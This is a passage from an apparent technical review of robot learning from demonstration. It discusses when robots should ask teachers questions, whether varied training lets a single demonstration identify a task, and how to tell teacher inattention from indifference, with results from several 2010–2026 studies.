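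When the researchers trained classifiers on 12 examples, automatic feature selection gave no significant improvement over using all 84 features, because so few examples contain too little evidence about which features are irrelevant. Classifiers that used the features people had selected were significantly more accurate. With 100 examples, the best automatic method did about as well as the people. Asking therefore helped most when examples were few, as they usually are in learning from demonstration.

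Bullard and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that with 12 examples people communicated the relevant features better by naming them than by choosing good examples. Selecting relevant features also worked better than crossing out irrelevant ones.

In a follow-up survey, 48 people chose features for three other tasks. Their choices largely matched features that earlier research had found useful for playing Pacman and for steering a robot through a crowd. Their choices did not match for recognising fire and smoke in thermal images, because the candidates were quantities such as the skewness of pixel intensities. People can tell a robot which features matter only if they understand what those features represent, and many features inside a trained network probably correspond to nothing a teacher could name.

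A few well-chosen questions about features can make later teaching faster. Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, taught a system nine spatial concepts, such as "near" and "upright". The system first asked whether the concept involved a single object, whether absolute or relative position mattered, and whether size mattered. It used the answers to remove unnecessary inputs, and then learned all nine concepts faster from labels or demonstrations. But the answers were simulated, and the system still needed several hundred labels per concept. An expert could give 100 labels in two minutes but needed ten minutes for 100 demonstrations. The system could still learn well with up to about 10% wrong labels, but did much worse at 25%.

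The order of steps can be a feature too. In *Discovering task constraints through observation and active learning* (2014), Hayes and Scassellati had a robot build a graph of the ways people ordered the actions in a task, and use it to generate questions about the constraints. In a pilot study with three kinds of task structure, feature-based queries helped the robot learn the constraints from relatively few demonstrations, especially when several people were teaching. The results were similar for 12 food-preparation tasks with simulated teachers modelled on the participants. Different teachers are likely to follow different orders, and the robot can ask whether any of those orders is required.

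### Asking about what the demonstrations left open

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use preference queries, in which the robot shows two movements and the teacher picks the better one. The teacher doesn't have to describe a feature or guide the robot's arm. The robot interprets the choice with the noisily rational model, treating the two movements as the only options.

The robot looks for the pair of movements whose comparison it expects to reveal the most about the reward weights. Its starting beliefs come from earlier demonstrations, which can be misleading. Suppose someone demonstrating how to carry coffee is careful about the laptop but not about how close the cup gets to a person. The robot may wrongly conclude that distance to the person matters little, and then use its first questions to correct that mistake.

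Merker and colleagues therefore sort the features into three groups before the robot asks any questions. The robot keeps what it learned about features the teacher demonstrated well, and assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, have weights near zero. Underspecified features matter to the teacher, but the demonstrations don't show how to treat them. For these, the robot discards its conclusions and starts with no preference among the possible weights. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the underspecified features, so the formula selects questions about them. The robot also tells the teacher which feature it is unsure about.

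In simulation, movements based on the reward learned this way scored 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. But the researchers had told the participants what the robot should achieve and had given the robot the correct grouping of the features. The study therefore shows that a robot can ask good questions once it knows which features are underspecified. The grouping can be wrong. For example, the robot might treat a well-demonstrated feature as underspecified and discard what it had correctly learned about it.

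Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the feature named in the explanation relative to everything else. The simulations point to the same problem. When only one feature was underspecified, questions with explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. A teacher who considers only the distance to the person doesn't show the robot how to trade that off against the distance to the laptop.

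Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering questions with that of an earlier group of participants, who had guided a robot's arm through corrective demonstrations. Answering questions was much less physically demanding, at 3.8 against 31.7 on the workload questionnaire. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, but the difference was not significant, and there is little evidence that answering questions reduced mental effort.

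### When to interrupt

Demonstrations can be a quicker way to teach than answering questions. In the 2012 study, a feature query took about 17 seconds, including the answer, and a demonstration query took about 31. At those speeds, asking about each of 20 details would take more than five and a half minutes. Five demonstrations with the details set at random would vary nearly all of them and take just over two and a half minutes, not counting the time to rearrange the scene. Questions are most useful when only a few details are in doubt, or when the teacher can't easily vary them.

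People also dislike too many questions. In Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, 24 people used paper shapes to teach the robot Simon simple concepts, such as a "house", which was a pink triangle of any size above a square of any size and colour. Depending on the condition, Simon never asked questions, asked after every example, asked when it judged a question worthwhile, or asked only when invited.

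When Simon never asked questions, only six of the 24 participants taught it the concept exactly, and participants tended to overestimate how much it had learned. All three ways of asking led to significantly better learning, though practice may explain part of the improvement because everyone taught the silent version first. Participants felt less in control when Simon asked after every example, and some complained of being bombarded with questions. When they had to choose, two thirds preferred inviting Simon's questions to letting it decide when to ask. Asking didn't save significant time, because people kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept. They also left some questions unanswered, so a robot can't count on getting the information it asks for.

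*PARTNR* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2022) lets the user set the balance between interruptions and mistakes. Its policy assigns a score to each place where the robot could pick something up or put it down. The robot finds the separate peaks in these scores and rescales them to add up to one. If the highest peak is below a threshold, the robot asks for a demonstration. In one example, the red block that the user asked for scored 0.45 and an orange block 0.39, so the robot might ask.

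The threshold adapts to the teacher's responses. The user chooses a sensitivity, which is the share of cases needing help in which the robot should ask for it:

sensitivity = needed help and asked / (needed help and asked + needed help but didn't ask)

If the recent figure is below the chosen one, the threshold rises and the robot asks more often. If it is above, the threshold falls.

In a simulated task of putting coloured blocks in bowls, PARTNR gathered half of its 1,500 demonstrations by asking. It succeeded with 80.3% of commands, against 62.7% for a policy given all 1,500 in advance. With new colours, the figures were 78.3% and 16.7%, but only PARTNR could collect demonstrations with those colours, so much of that gap reflects different training data. With 20% fewer demonstrations than the other policy, PARTNR still did better when the other policy had 1,500 (68.0% against 62.7% with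 familiar colours), but did worse when it had 1,000 (39.3% against 51.7%).

### The robot that is sure and wrong

PARTNR counts a failure to ask only if the teacher notices the mistake and corrects it. If nobody is watching, the robot's estimate of its own sensitivity will be too high, and it will ask less often than the user wanted. The threshold can protect against confident mistakes only while someone supervises the robot.

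Choosing questions by expected information has a similar weakness, because the robot calculates it from its own beliefs. After seeing one green ball, the robot that can distinguish 100 colours is 99% sure that colour matters, because of the size principle. It therefore expects to gain only 0.08 bits from a question about colour, compared with 0.92 bits from a question about type. If the teacher wants balls of any colour, the robot is unlikely to ask the question that would correct its mistake. A robot whose training tasks never depended on colour may be just as sure that colour doesn't matter, and would then expect to gain almost nothing by asking about it.

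Sometimes the robot can't formulate the right question. The robot that Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues taught to carry coffee had no feature for the distance to its teacher's body, and it was confident that the task was to avoid the laptop. Questions about its existing features would not have revealed the missing one, but a label query could have. If the robot had removed the laptop from its plans and shown a movement that passed close to the teacher, who would have objected, none of its hypotheses could have explained the objection. But the robot expected the teacher to approve of that movement, so the formula would have given it no reason to show it.

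One remedy is for the robot to show the teacher a few planned movements in new scenes, even when it has high confidence in the task it has inferred. This sometimes interrupts the teacher unnecessarily, and it works only if one of the scenes exposes the error. The robot can also ask an open question, such as whether there is anything else to be careful about. It then doesn't need to identify a particular feature to ask about, but the teacher has to think of everything that matters, including things that seem too obvious to mention.

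## Does varied training make one demonstration enough?

Every question takes the teacher's time, and a robot that could work out the answer from the demonstration would not have to ask. Some researchers who train robots on many tasks think that enough variety in training will make this possible. The robotics company Skild AI makes this case in *Introducing S1*, its August 2026 announcement of a new model. In training, the demonstration may come from a different scene, viewpoint or body, so the company argues that the policy can predict the right actions only by learning what the demonstrator intended.

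The opposing view is that a demonstration often doesn't contain enough information to identify the task, however well the robot has learned to interpret it. Nguyen and colleagues note that in a cluttered scene the same actions can fit several objectives. If so, the robot will still need to be told the goal in words or to ask about it. Both sides expect varied training to help but disagree about how much ambiguity it can remove.

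### When the scene gives the task away

A policy can ignore the demonstration if the scene already reveals the task, which may be why ICRT made no progress when trained only on DROID. When one scene allows many tasks, the policy has to use the demonstration to determine which one is intended.

If a scene allows k equally common tasks, the demonstration has to supply log₂ k bits of information, which is zero when k is 1. Patel and colleagues built simulated scenes with two identical bowls and nine places to put one of them. Each scene allows up to 18 tasks, so the demonstration has to supply up to about 4.2 bits.

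Even in an ambiguous scene, the policy may gain little from using the demonstration, because much of what happens next is the same for every task. In *JEDI* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), a network compresses a demonstration into a few vectors and uses them, along with the robot's current view, to predict what the camera will show at the next important moment, such as when the gripper closes. When the researchers substituted a demonstration of another task in the same scene, the prediction error rose by only 11%. The table and walls look the same whichever object the robot picks up, so the network could predict most of the image without the demonstration.

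Liang and colleagues then added a penalty that applies whenever a wrong demonstration fails to make the prediction clearly worse. In the full system, the error with a wrong demonstration was 2.21 times as large. In a simulated scene that allows ten tasks, the robot received one demonstration and no instruction. It reached the demonstrated goal in 34.1% of trials when the network had learned only from errors in its actions, 46.3% when it had also learned to predict images, and 74.9% with the penalty as well.

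Many standard tests can't show whether a robot uses the demonstration, because the scene or a short instruction already identifies the task. On the original LIBERO tasks, Patel and colleagues found that a policy given a demonstration (97.5%) performed almost the same as one given an instruction (96.2%), so they generated new tasks.

### Two thousand drawings

The Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP) divides a demonstration into chunks, usually one second long. Each chunk contains one camera image, the position of the hand and every action up to the next image. One network uses the robot's current view to select the relevant chunks, and another generates the next actions from them. Training uses pairs of recordings of the same task, as in ICRT.

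The largest set of tasks had 2,000 randomly generated line drawings, each demonstrated five times with the board at a different angle every time. Patel and colleagues tested the policy on 50 new hand-drawn figures. It saw each figure drawn once, then had to reproduce it on a board at another angle. On average, BPP's lines were 3.4 pixels from the correct ones, and ICRT's were 5.1 pixels away. BPP was more accurate mostly because it generates its actions by diffusion, which gradually refines random noise.

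A third policy received a picture of the finished drawing instead of a demonstration. It did well on drawings from its training, but its error on new ones was about five times BPP's. On a real arm, with 1,000 training drawings, BPP's error on new drawings was about half the picture policy's. The picture fully specifies what to draw, so most of the demonstration's advantage here must come from showing how to draw it.

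When the researchers held the total number of demonstrations fixed, policies trained on a few demonstrations of many drawings did better on new figures than policies trained on many demonstrations of a few drawings. With five demonstrations per drawing, the error kept falling until the policy had trained on about 1,000 drawings. Policies trained only on figures with one to three parts did poorly on complicated ones, and those trained on figures with four to six parts did best.

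The tasks with bowls, and another set in which the robot performs two actions in a row, needed only a few hundred training tasks. Training left out ten combinations of starting place and destination, although the policy had seen each place in training. BPP succeeded 13.2% more often on these combinations than a policy that had the same action generator but received an instruction. On unfamiliar two-step sequences it did 10.7% better, or 20.8% better when the training data left out the second steps as separate tasks. The instructions named every step, so this advantage also seems to come from seeing how the steps look and fit together.

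Patel and colleagues also examined which chunks of the demonstration the policy attended to as it worked. In the drawing tasks, its attention moved along the demonstration in step with its progress. When they returned a half-finished drawing to an earlier state, its attention moved back from chunk 11 to chunk 7, which matched the restored board, and then moved forward again. In the tasks with objects, its attention moved from one milestone to the next, such as the next object to pick up.

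BPP thus uses the demonstration as a series of intermediate goals. This is a good way to reproduce a drawing, because every line belongs to the task and the policy doesn't have to filter out incidental actions.

### Three ways to fold a sweater

When the same policy had trained on only three tasks, demonstrations worked less well than language instructions. Patel and colleagues recorded about 150 demonstrations each of folding a sweater's left sleeve, folding its right sleeve, and folding the bottom edge up to the top. They added about 1,000 recordings of people correcting errors. The sweater always started flat, so the robot couldn't tell from the scene which fold the teacher wanted. A two-armed robot then attempted each fold 25 times after a new demonstration and 25 times after a language instruction.

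| Intended fold | Success with an instruction | Success with a demonstration | Wrong fold after a demonstration | Sleeve dropped after a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left sleeve | 24 | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Right sleeve | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom up | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 |

After demonstrations of folding the left sleeve, the robot folded the right sleeve once and the bottom up once. After demonstrations of folding the bottom up, it folded the right sleeve six times. In the other four failures, the right gripper correctly grasped the bottom edge, but the left gripper then folded the left sleeve, so the robot changed task halfway through. It carried out the wrong folds competently. When given an instruction, the robot failed only once, by dropping a sleeve.

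These counts separate choosing the right task from completing it, which HOST's results combined into one success rate. With a demonstration, the robot chose the right fold in 63 of 75 runs (84%) and completed it in 59 of those 63 (94%). With an instruction, it chose the right fold every time.

The result also shows that an ambiguous scene is not enough to make a policy infer the task correctly. The policy had to use the demonstration to choose a fold, but with only three folds it could rely on the wrong details. Two yes-or-no details, such as whether the recording is long and whether the background is cluttered, are enough to tell three tasks apart. Telling 2,000 drawings apart would take at least 11, and the policy would also have to memorise what to draw for each combination. Following the lines is then easier, and it also works for new drawings. Patel and colleagues likewise suspect that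 BPP learned chance associations between a fold and its background, though they didn't test this and trained only one model for the experiment.

### A hundred thousand hours of data

Skild AI compared demonstrations with instructions on a much larger scale. It trained both kinds of policy on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of recordings. The two kinds had the same data, computing power and network design, except for the part that takes in the demonstration or instruction. Ren, Wang and colleagues published a similar comparison in *Any2Act* (November 2026). Their full data set contained 1.2 million robot recordings of 10,000 tasks, and their policy received an instruction either alone or with one demonstration.

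| Experiment | Test tasks | Training data | With a demonstration | With an instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | Seen in training | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Skild AI | Unseen | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |
| Ren and colleagues | Unseen | 400 hours | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Ren and colleagues | Unseen | 10,000 hours | 57.5% | 13.7% |

The first row resembles the sweater experiment. With familiar tasks and relatively little data, policies identified the task more reliably from words than from demonstrations. Skild AI's explanation is that a policy can overfit to a few videos because each contains so much detail. With more data, demonstrations overtook instructions on familiar tasks too. The gap became very large on unseen tasks. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, it grew from 4.8 to 43.8 percentage points.

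The two companies' figures measure different things. Ren and colleagues count completed tasks, with 100 trials of each task. Skild AI reports the average success rate per step, and when the robot failed a step, a person intervened so that it could attempt the next one. If every step succeeded 66% of the time independently of the others, the robot would complete a ten-step task without help in only about 1.6% of attempts. The actual completion rate is probably higher because failures tend to cluster in the hardest tasks, but Skild AI doesn't report that rate or the number of trials.

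Per-step scores also make it harder to tell whether the robot understood the task. Suppose it puts the wrong plant in the pot and a person swaps in the right one. The robot loses credit for that step, but its camera now shows the right plant in the pot. A robot that had misread the whole demonstration could still do well on later steps.

Both experiments increased the hours of data without separately controlling the number of tasks, so the drawing experiment remains the clearest evidence that variety itself matters. Varied data is also not enough for every design. Ren and colleagues retrained HOST on their own recordings and tested it on the same unseen tasks as their policy. HOST succeeded in 15.7% of trials, compared with 57.5% for their policy. HOST's developers might have gotten better results from it, but a gap this large suggests that the way a policy uses the demonstration matters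 a lot.

S1's most striking results involve movements missing from its training. After seeing one video, the robot flipped a pancake. Skild AI's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, said the company then searched its data for flipping of any kind and found none (Wessling, 2026, *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*). This is good evidence that a video can teach a robot a new movement. However, the goal was fairly obvious, since a half-cooked pancake and a spatula don't suggest many other tasks.

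### Changed scenes and corrected demonstrations

A robot that understands the purpose of a demonstration should still succeed when the scene changes. Skild AI tested S1 at five levels of change:

1. The objects and their positions stay the same.
2. Every object moves by 15 centimetres and turns by 30 degrees.
3. Every object moves by 30 centimetres and turns by 45 degrees.
4. Different objects with the same uses replace the originals, and heights change by about 15 centimetres.
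5. The objects are placed so that the robot has to perform half of its actions with the other arm.

In one series of tests, the company measured these changes relative to the training conditions. At the fifth level, the policy given instructions lost up to three times as much of its performance as the one given demonstrations. In the other series, which measured changes relative to the demonstration, S1 coped with moved and replaced objects, and its success fell substantially only when it had to use the other arm. This is strong evidence that S1 doesn't just replay the recorded path. But as in HOST's tests, none of the changes affected what the teacher wanted.

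Some of the company's examples come closer to testing whether S1 infers what the person intended. In one demonstration, a person dropped an egg too early and made a mess, and S1 performed the same step with a controlled motion. In another, a person watered a plant from a watering can, and the robot used a cup of water because that was all it had. In a third, a person filled a glass with juice, and S1 topped up a glass that was already nearly full.

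The juice example is the most informative of the three. The video fits both "fill the glass" and "pour this much juice", but only "fill the glass" explains why the robot stopped early. But a policy that had learned to stop pouring whenever a glass was full would have done the same after any video of pouring. The cup of water example is weaker evidence because the robot had nothing else to water the plant with.

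In the egg example, the robot relied on what people usually want, which was helpful. The same behavior would be a mistake if the teacher used an unusual method for a reason, such as pouring tea from a height to make it froth. Skild AI doesn't say how often S1 made such changes or how often they were unwelcome.

In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested substitutions like the cup more systematically. They used four levels of difference between a human video and the robot's scene. At the first level nothing changes, at the second the objects move, and at the third other objects of the same kind replace them. At the fourth, the robot has to reach the same end with something that works differently, such as a tap in place of a teapot. Four models trained on up to 45 other tasks and then on ten demonstrations of each new task. On a real robot, their average success rates at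 the four levels were 42%, 42%, 39% and 29%. The best model's success rate fell from 56% to 29% at the last level. In simulation, none of the 15 models succeeded more than 13% of the time on new tasks without further training.

S1's fourth level allows only objects with the same uses, so it corresponds to the third step here. S1 has no comparable measurement for the last step. Zhou and colleagues' models had far less varied training, so their results don't show that S1 would have the same difficulty.

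The benchmark also depends on someone deciding the purpose of the action in the video. It counts filling a cup from a tap as achieving the same purpose as filling it from a teapot. But the purposes differ if the person wanted tea, and you can't tell from the video alone whether they did.

### A model that nobody trained to imitate

The systems above were trained to follow demonstrations. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, also from August 2026, describes a model that instead learned from continuous recordings of activity in homes, warehouses, factories and other places. Nobody paired recordings of the same task or rewarded the model for adapting to an example.

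The model's memory covers the last 30 seconds. To teach it a task, a user inserts into that memory a 3-to-12-second recording, usually made with a pair of handheld grippers. On ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. After ten gradient steps on five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) for each task, it succeeded 83% of the time.

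Generalist AI isn't sure why this works. One of its hypotheses is that the model learned from the repetition in physical work. When someone packs a row of boxes, the way they packed the earlier ones helps predict how they will pack the next, so the model may have learned to detect a pattern and continue it. If this is right, ordinary recordings contain many natural pairs of demonstrations, and sufficiently varied data could teach imitation without anyone sorting it into tasks.

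The 59% figure doesn't show how much the model relied on the demonstration. A closed jar in front of a robot already suggests opening it, and the announcement gives no success rates for the same scenes without a demonstration or with a demonstration of a different task. The company does show a robot unzipping a pencil pouch after one recording, then taking money out of it after another. The recordings may have determined which task it did, but the pouch was closed the first time and open the second, which could also explain the difference.

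Generalist AI also reports that models lightly fine-tuned to put a single block into a single bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category when there were several, though no one had taught them to. The company regards this as a form of physical common sense. The models had learned the original task through fine-tuning, not from a single demonstration in memory.

Putting one block in one bowl is consistent with both sorting the blocks and putting them all in the same bowl. Nothing in the fine-tuning data favoured sorting, so the model's choice to sort must come from its task prior. That choice would be wrong if the user wanted every block in the same bowl.

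Generalist AI found that improvisation became stronger with fewer gradient steps, presumably because the model stayed closer to what it had learned earlier. Bayes' rule would lead us to expect this, since the prior matters more when the teacher shows less. Varied training can make that prior broader and more accurate, but it can't adapt the prior to a particular person whose wishes aren't clear from the demonstration.

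### Following a demonstration and understanding it

Giving a robot the wrong demonstration is the most direct way to check whether it uses the demonstration at all. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) replaced a policy's 20 demonstrations of a task with 20 of a different task, and success on eight unfamiliar tasks fell from 26.2% to 0.6%. Ren and colleagues gave a real robot a correct instruction with a demonstration that contradicted it, for example by showing a different object or order. Success on the instructed task fell from 67.3% to 23.7%. When the task was to put an apple, a pumpkin and a gourd into a pot, the robot followed the instructed order in 96% of trials after a correct demonstration and 14% after a wrong one.

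Like the results for StellaVLA, these show that a demonstration can override the instruction that came with it, but this doesn't always happen. Liang and colleagues gave their policy an instruction saying which of two objects to put away first, along with eight demonstrations of the opposite order. The policy followed the instruction in 78.8% of trials. When the instruction didn't mention the order, the policy followed the demonstrated order in 84.1% of trials. Both groups had omitted the instruction in part of the training, so that omission doesn't explain why their results differ. A user can't assume that a robot that follows demonstrations well will also follow a spoken correction.

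A robot could pass all these tests by copying every detail. Liang and colleagues count it as a success when the policy picks up the objects in the demonstrated order, whether or not a teacher would care about the order. Tests with changed scenes have the opposite bias, because a robot does well on them by ignoring whatever changed. To understand the teacher, a robot has to follow some details and ignore others in the same demonstration. None of these experiments measures how it chooses when the demonstration doesn't show which details matter.

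The choice also has an upper limit that no amount of training can raise. For each demonstration d, the best a robot can do is pick the most likely task t, so its accuracy can't exceed

Σ_d P(d) × max_t P(t | d)

Suppose 70% of teachers want any ball and 30% want only green ones, and all of them pick up the nearest ball, which is green. A robot that has learned these proportions perfectly will collect balls of every colour. It will be right 70% of the time and fail every teacher who wants only green balls. A one-word instruction from the teacher, or an answer to one question, would raise the highest possible success rate to 100%.

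Varied training can help more if teachers with different goals behave differently. For example, someone who wants only green balls may reach past a closer red one, and a robot with varied training could learn to notice this. More varied training may therefore make one demonstration enough if people's intentions usually show in what they do, but robots will still need words and questions if different intentions often lead to the same movements.

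### An experiment that could decide between the two views

An experiment with deliberately ambiguous demonstrations could measure both the robot's ability and the limit. It might go as follows:

1. Each teacher receives one of three goals in private: put away cups, put away red things, or put away whatever is on the left. The goals are equally common.
2. The teacher demonstrates the goal once in a scene where a red cup stands on the left and nothing else fits any of the goals. The teacher also says one sentence, which the researchers record separately.
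3. The robot gets a new scene with a blue cup in the middle, a red bowl on the right and a green box on the left. Each goal now calls for a different object.
4. The researchers note which object the robot reaches for first, even if it then drops it.
5. They repeat the test without a demonstration, with the demonstration alone, with the demonstration and the sentence, and with the demonstration and the teacher's answer to one question from the robot.
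6. They compare policies that trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks, with the same total hours of data. Each training set includes tasks that depend on kind, colour and position.
7. Other people watch the same demonstrations and guess the goals.

A robot that ignores the demonstration would choose correctly in a third of the trials. If variety is enough, accuracy with the demonstration alone should rise with the number of training tasks until the sentence and the question add almost nothing. If the demonstration lacks the information, accuracy should level off well below that, and people watching it should do little better than the robot. If they do much better, the demonstration contains the information and the robot hasn't learned to use it. With about 80 trials per condition, the experiment would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% accuracy.

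In the second step's scene, teachers have almost no way to reveal their goal. A second version could offer several cups, several red things and several objects on the left, and ask half of the teachers to make their goal clear. Ho and colleagues found that people choose more revealing routes when they are trying to show a goal, so this version would test whether a robot with varied training can benefit from such choices. If it can, brief advice to the teacher might replace a question.

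## Does a feature that varies not matter to the teacher?

Suppose a teacher guides a robot's arm ten times to show it how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop ranges from a few centimetres to half a metre. Under the variability principle, a feature that varies freely is not part of the task, so the robot can ignore the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues object that the teacher may be inattentive rather than indifferent, caring about the laptop but too busy keeping the cup level to watch it.

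A robot that mistakes a teacher's inattention for indifference will carry coffee over the laptop, while one that mistakes indifference for inattention will take unnecessary detours or ask unnecessary questions. Supporters of the variability principle can argue that people usually pay attention to what they care about, so variation is a good enough guide to what doesn't matter to them. Merker and colleagues think demonstrations alone can't settle the matter and the robot has to go back to the teacher.

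### Caring about a feature and attending to it

The usual noisily rational model has a single β for the whole demonstration, so it can't describe a teacher who is careful about the cup and careless about the laptop. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own level of attention:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the total of feature i along the movement, θᵢ is how much the teacher cares about it, and βᵢ is how closely the teacher attends to it while demonstrating. The teacher's behaviour depends on θᵢ and βᵢ only through their product.

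For example, suppose two paths are alike except that one keeps further from the laptop, which makes its total for that feature two units higher. The odds that the teacher takes the safer path are then exp(2βθ) to 1.

| Teacher | Caring (θ) | Attention (β) | Product | Chance of taking the safer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and attends | 2 | 1 | 2 | 98% |
| Cares but doesn't attend | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
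| Doesn't care | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares a lot, attends a little | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Cares a little, attends fully | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% |

A teacher who cares about a feature but doesn't attend to it behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about it. More demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish the two, because they would only improve the estimate of the product of how much the teacher cares and how much they attend.

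### From variance to a request

The method that Merker and colleagues propose, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, tries to change the teacher's attention and see what happens. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2, receives a description of the task and a list of features. For each feature, it decides whether a typical person would consider it necessary. The prompt tells it to reject a feature whose relevance is unclear.
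2. The robot computes how much each remaining feature varies across the initial demonstrations.
3. It compares these variances with reference distributions. To build them, the researchers simulate teachers who attend to every possible combination of features, and record how much each feature varies when a teacher attends to it and when a teacher ignores it. This is necessary because a tilt and a distance have different scales.
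4. It finds the set of underspecified features that makes the observed variances most probable.
5. It names these features to the teacher, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
6. It learns one reward from both sets of demonstrations but assumes different attention in each. For the initial set, β is low for the doubtful features and high for the others. For the new set it is the other way round.

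The last step matters because demonstrations in which the teacher ignored a feature can make the learner underestimate its importance. For example, the teacher with θ = 2 in the table ignores the laptop in ten demonstrations and then pays attention to it in five, taking the safer path in about 9.9 of the 15 on average. A learner that assumes full attention in all 15 would infer a weight of 0.33, a sixth of the true one. If it leaves out the first ten when estimating this weight, the expected share of safer paths in the other five gives the correct weight of 2.

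The third step needs enough demonstrations to measure variance. Suppose a feature's spread doubles when the teacher ignores it, its values follow a normal distribution, and the teacher is equally likely to attend to it or ignore it. The best possible test would then give the wrong answer about 8% of the time after ten demonstrations and 26% after three. The experiments used ten initial demonstrations, which is many for a robot that should learn from a few.

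### Simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a cup of coffee. The features that mattered were the distances to a laptop and to a person, the height above the table, and the tilt of the cup. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of these features, then up to five more while attending only to what the robot had asked about. The researchers scored each learned reward by taking the 20 test movements it ranked highest and measuring their true reward relative to the range across all test movements.

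The method did better than asking about features at random, whichever single feature the teacher had ignored, and almost as well as a version that was given the right answer. When the teacher had ignored two features, the size of the advantage depended on which two. Ignoring the height above the table did little harm, because movements that did well on the other three features could also stay low by chance.

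The researchers then added the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen as distractors. When the language model screened the features, the method matched or beat the random questions in every case.

These tests favoured the method in two ways. The simulated teachers either optimised a feature or ignored it completely, and the reference distributions came from teachers of the same kind. More importantly, the teachers cared about every feature that belonged to the task and were indifferent only to things like the apple, which the language model was meant to remove. The simulation therefore never included a teacher, such as the owner of a broken laptop, who was indifferent to a feature that most people would care about.

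### Twelve people and a real arm

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm through the coffee task. The robot lacked information about the distance to a person in one part and about the distance to the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations in each part under each of three conditions: the robot only asked for demonstrations, first performed the movement it estimated to be best, or named the feature it was uncertain about.

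The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the reward score and what participants said they had emphasised. Merker and colleagues collected 24 such answers per condition, two from each person.

| Before asking, the robot | Change in reward score | Emphasised only the doubtful feature | Emphasised it and others | Emphasised only others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
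| Performed its planned movement | −0.016 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative, but the gap was about 0.04 on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards, so the practical benefit was small. Watching the robot seems to have misled some people about what was wrong, since they emphasised the doubtful feature less often than people who received no guidance.

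An ablation shows that most of the improvement depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. In the main comparison, the robot used separate attention levels only when it had named the feature, because otherwise it had no reason to assume what the teacher was watching. When the researchers removed this weighting, the change after an explanation fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, although the trend still favoured the explanation.

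This leaves open the possibility that a robot could get much of the benefit without saying anything, by discounting what the initial demonstrations suggest about features that varied widely. The ablation can't test this directly, because it switched the weighting of the old and new demonstrations on or off together. The study also had only 12 participants, so the result doesn't show that the explanation was useless.

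The explanation did change how people moved. When the robot asked about the distance to the person, the spread in people's average distance from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as without guidance, presumably because they had stopped paying attention to the laptop. The average distance from the named object hardly changed, but it varied more between participants. When that object was the person, the spread rose from 0.022 to 0.099. The request named the feature but not the kind of answer the robot needed. Some participants thought they should show a safe working distance, and others that they should stay as far away as possible. If several such people taught the same robot, it could wrongly infer from their disagreement that the distance didn't matter to them.

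### What the participants already knew

The robot always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it. A real detector will sometimes mistake a well-demonstrated feature for a poorly demonstrated one. In simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues found that this error gave the robot a worse reward at first, until the teacher's answers made up for it.

Participants had also heard all four goals at the start and again before each condition, so they couldn't be indifferent to the laptop and didn't have to work out for themselves that it mattered. The robot's list of features included the right ones, so the study didn't test what happens when a robot can't represent what the teacher cares about.

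The initial demonstrations were the same fixed set for everyone. In the later study on preference questions, they came from a simulated teacher whose attention to one feature was zero. The two studies therefore show what a robot can do after a teacher has been inattentive, but not how often real teachers are inattentive to something they care about, which is what the two sides disagree on.

Asking for a demonstration before asking whether the feature matters is also risky. A teacher who doesn't care about the laptop, but hears that the robot is unsure about it, may politely steer around it. Because the robot assumes that the teacher is paying close attention in the new demonstrations, it would infer a preference that the teacher doesn't have. As a future extension, Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot first ask whether the feature matters and only then ask for a demonstration. They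 expect the language model to have already removed most features that the teacher doesn't care about. In most cases, then, the model rather than the teacher decides which features don't matter, which works badly when the teacher has unusual preferences.

### Features that never varied

Merker and colleagues say that a feature can also be underspecified because it stayed constant during teaching. Their detector would miss this case, because it flags only features with high variance. If the laptop stands in a far corner and every sensible path passes it at about the same distance, that distance will vary little. The robot will assume the teacher controlled it carefully and won't ask about it.

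This can happen to several features at once. The simulated movements had many starting points and goals, so even well-controlled features varied somewhat. A person who always carries the cup from the same machine to the same chair will probably vary every feature less, and the robot may infer that the teaching was thorough. One remedy would be to build the reference distributions from movements possible in the teacher's own scene. If the distance to the laptop hardly varies among those movements either, its low variance in the demonstrations is not evidence that the teacher was controlling it.

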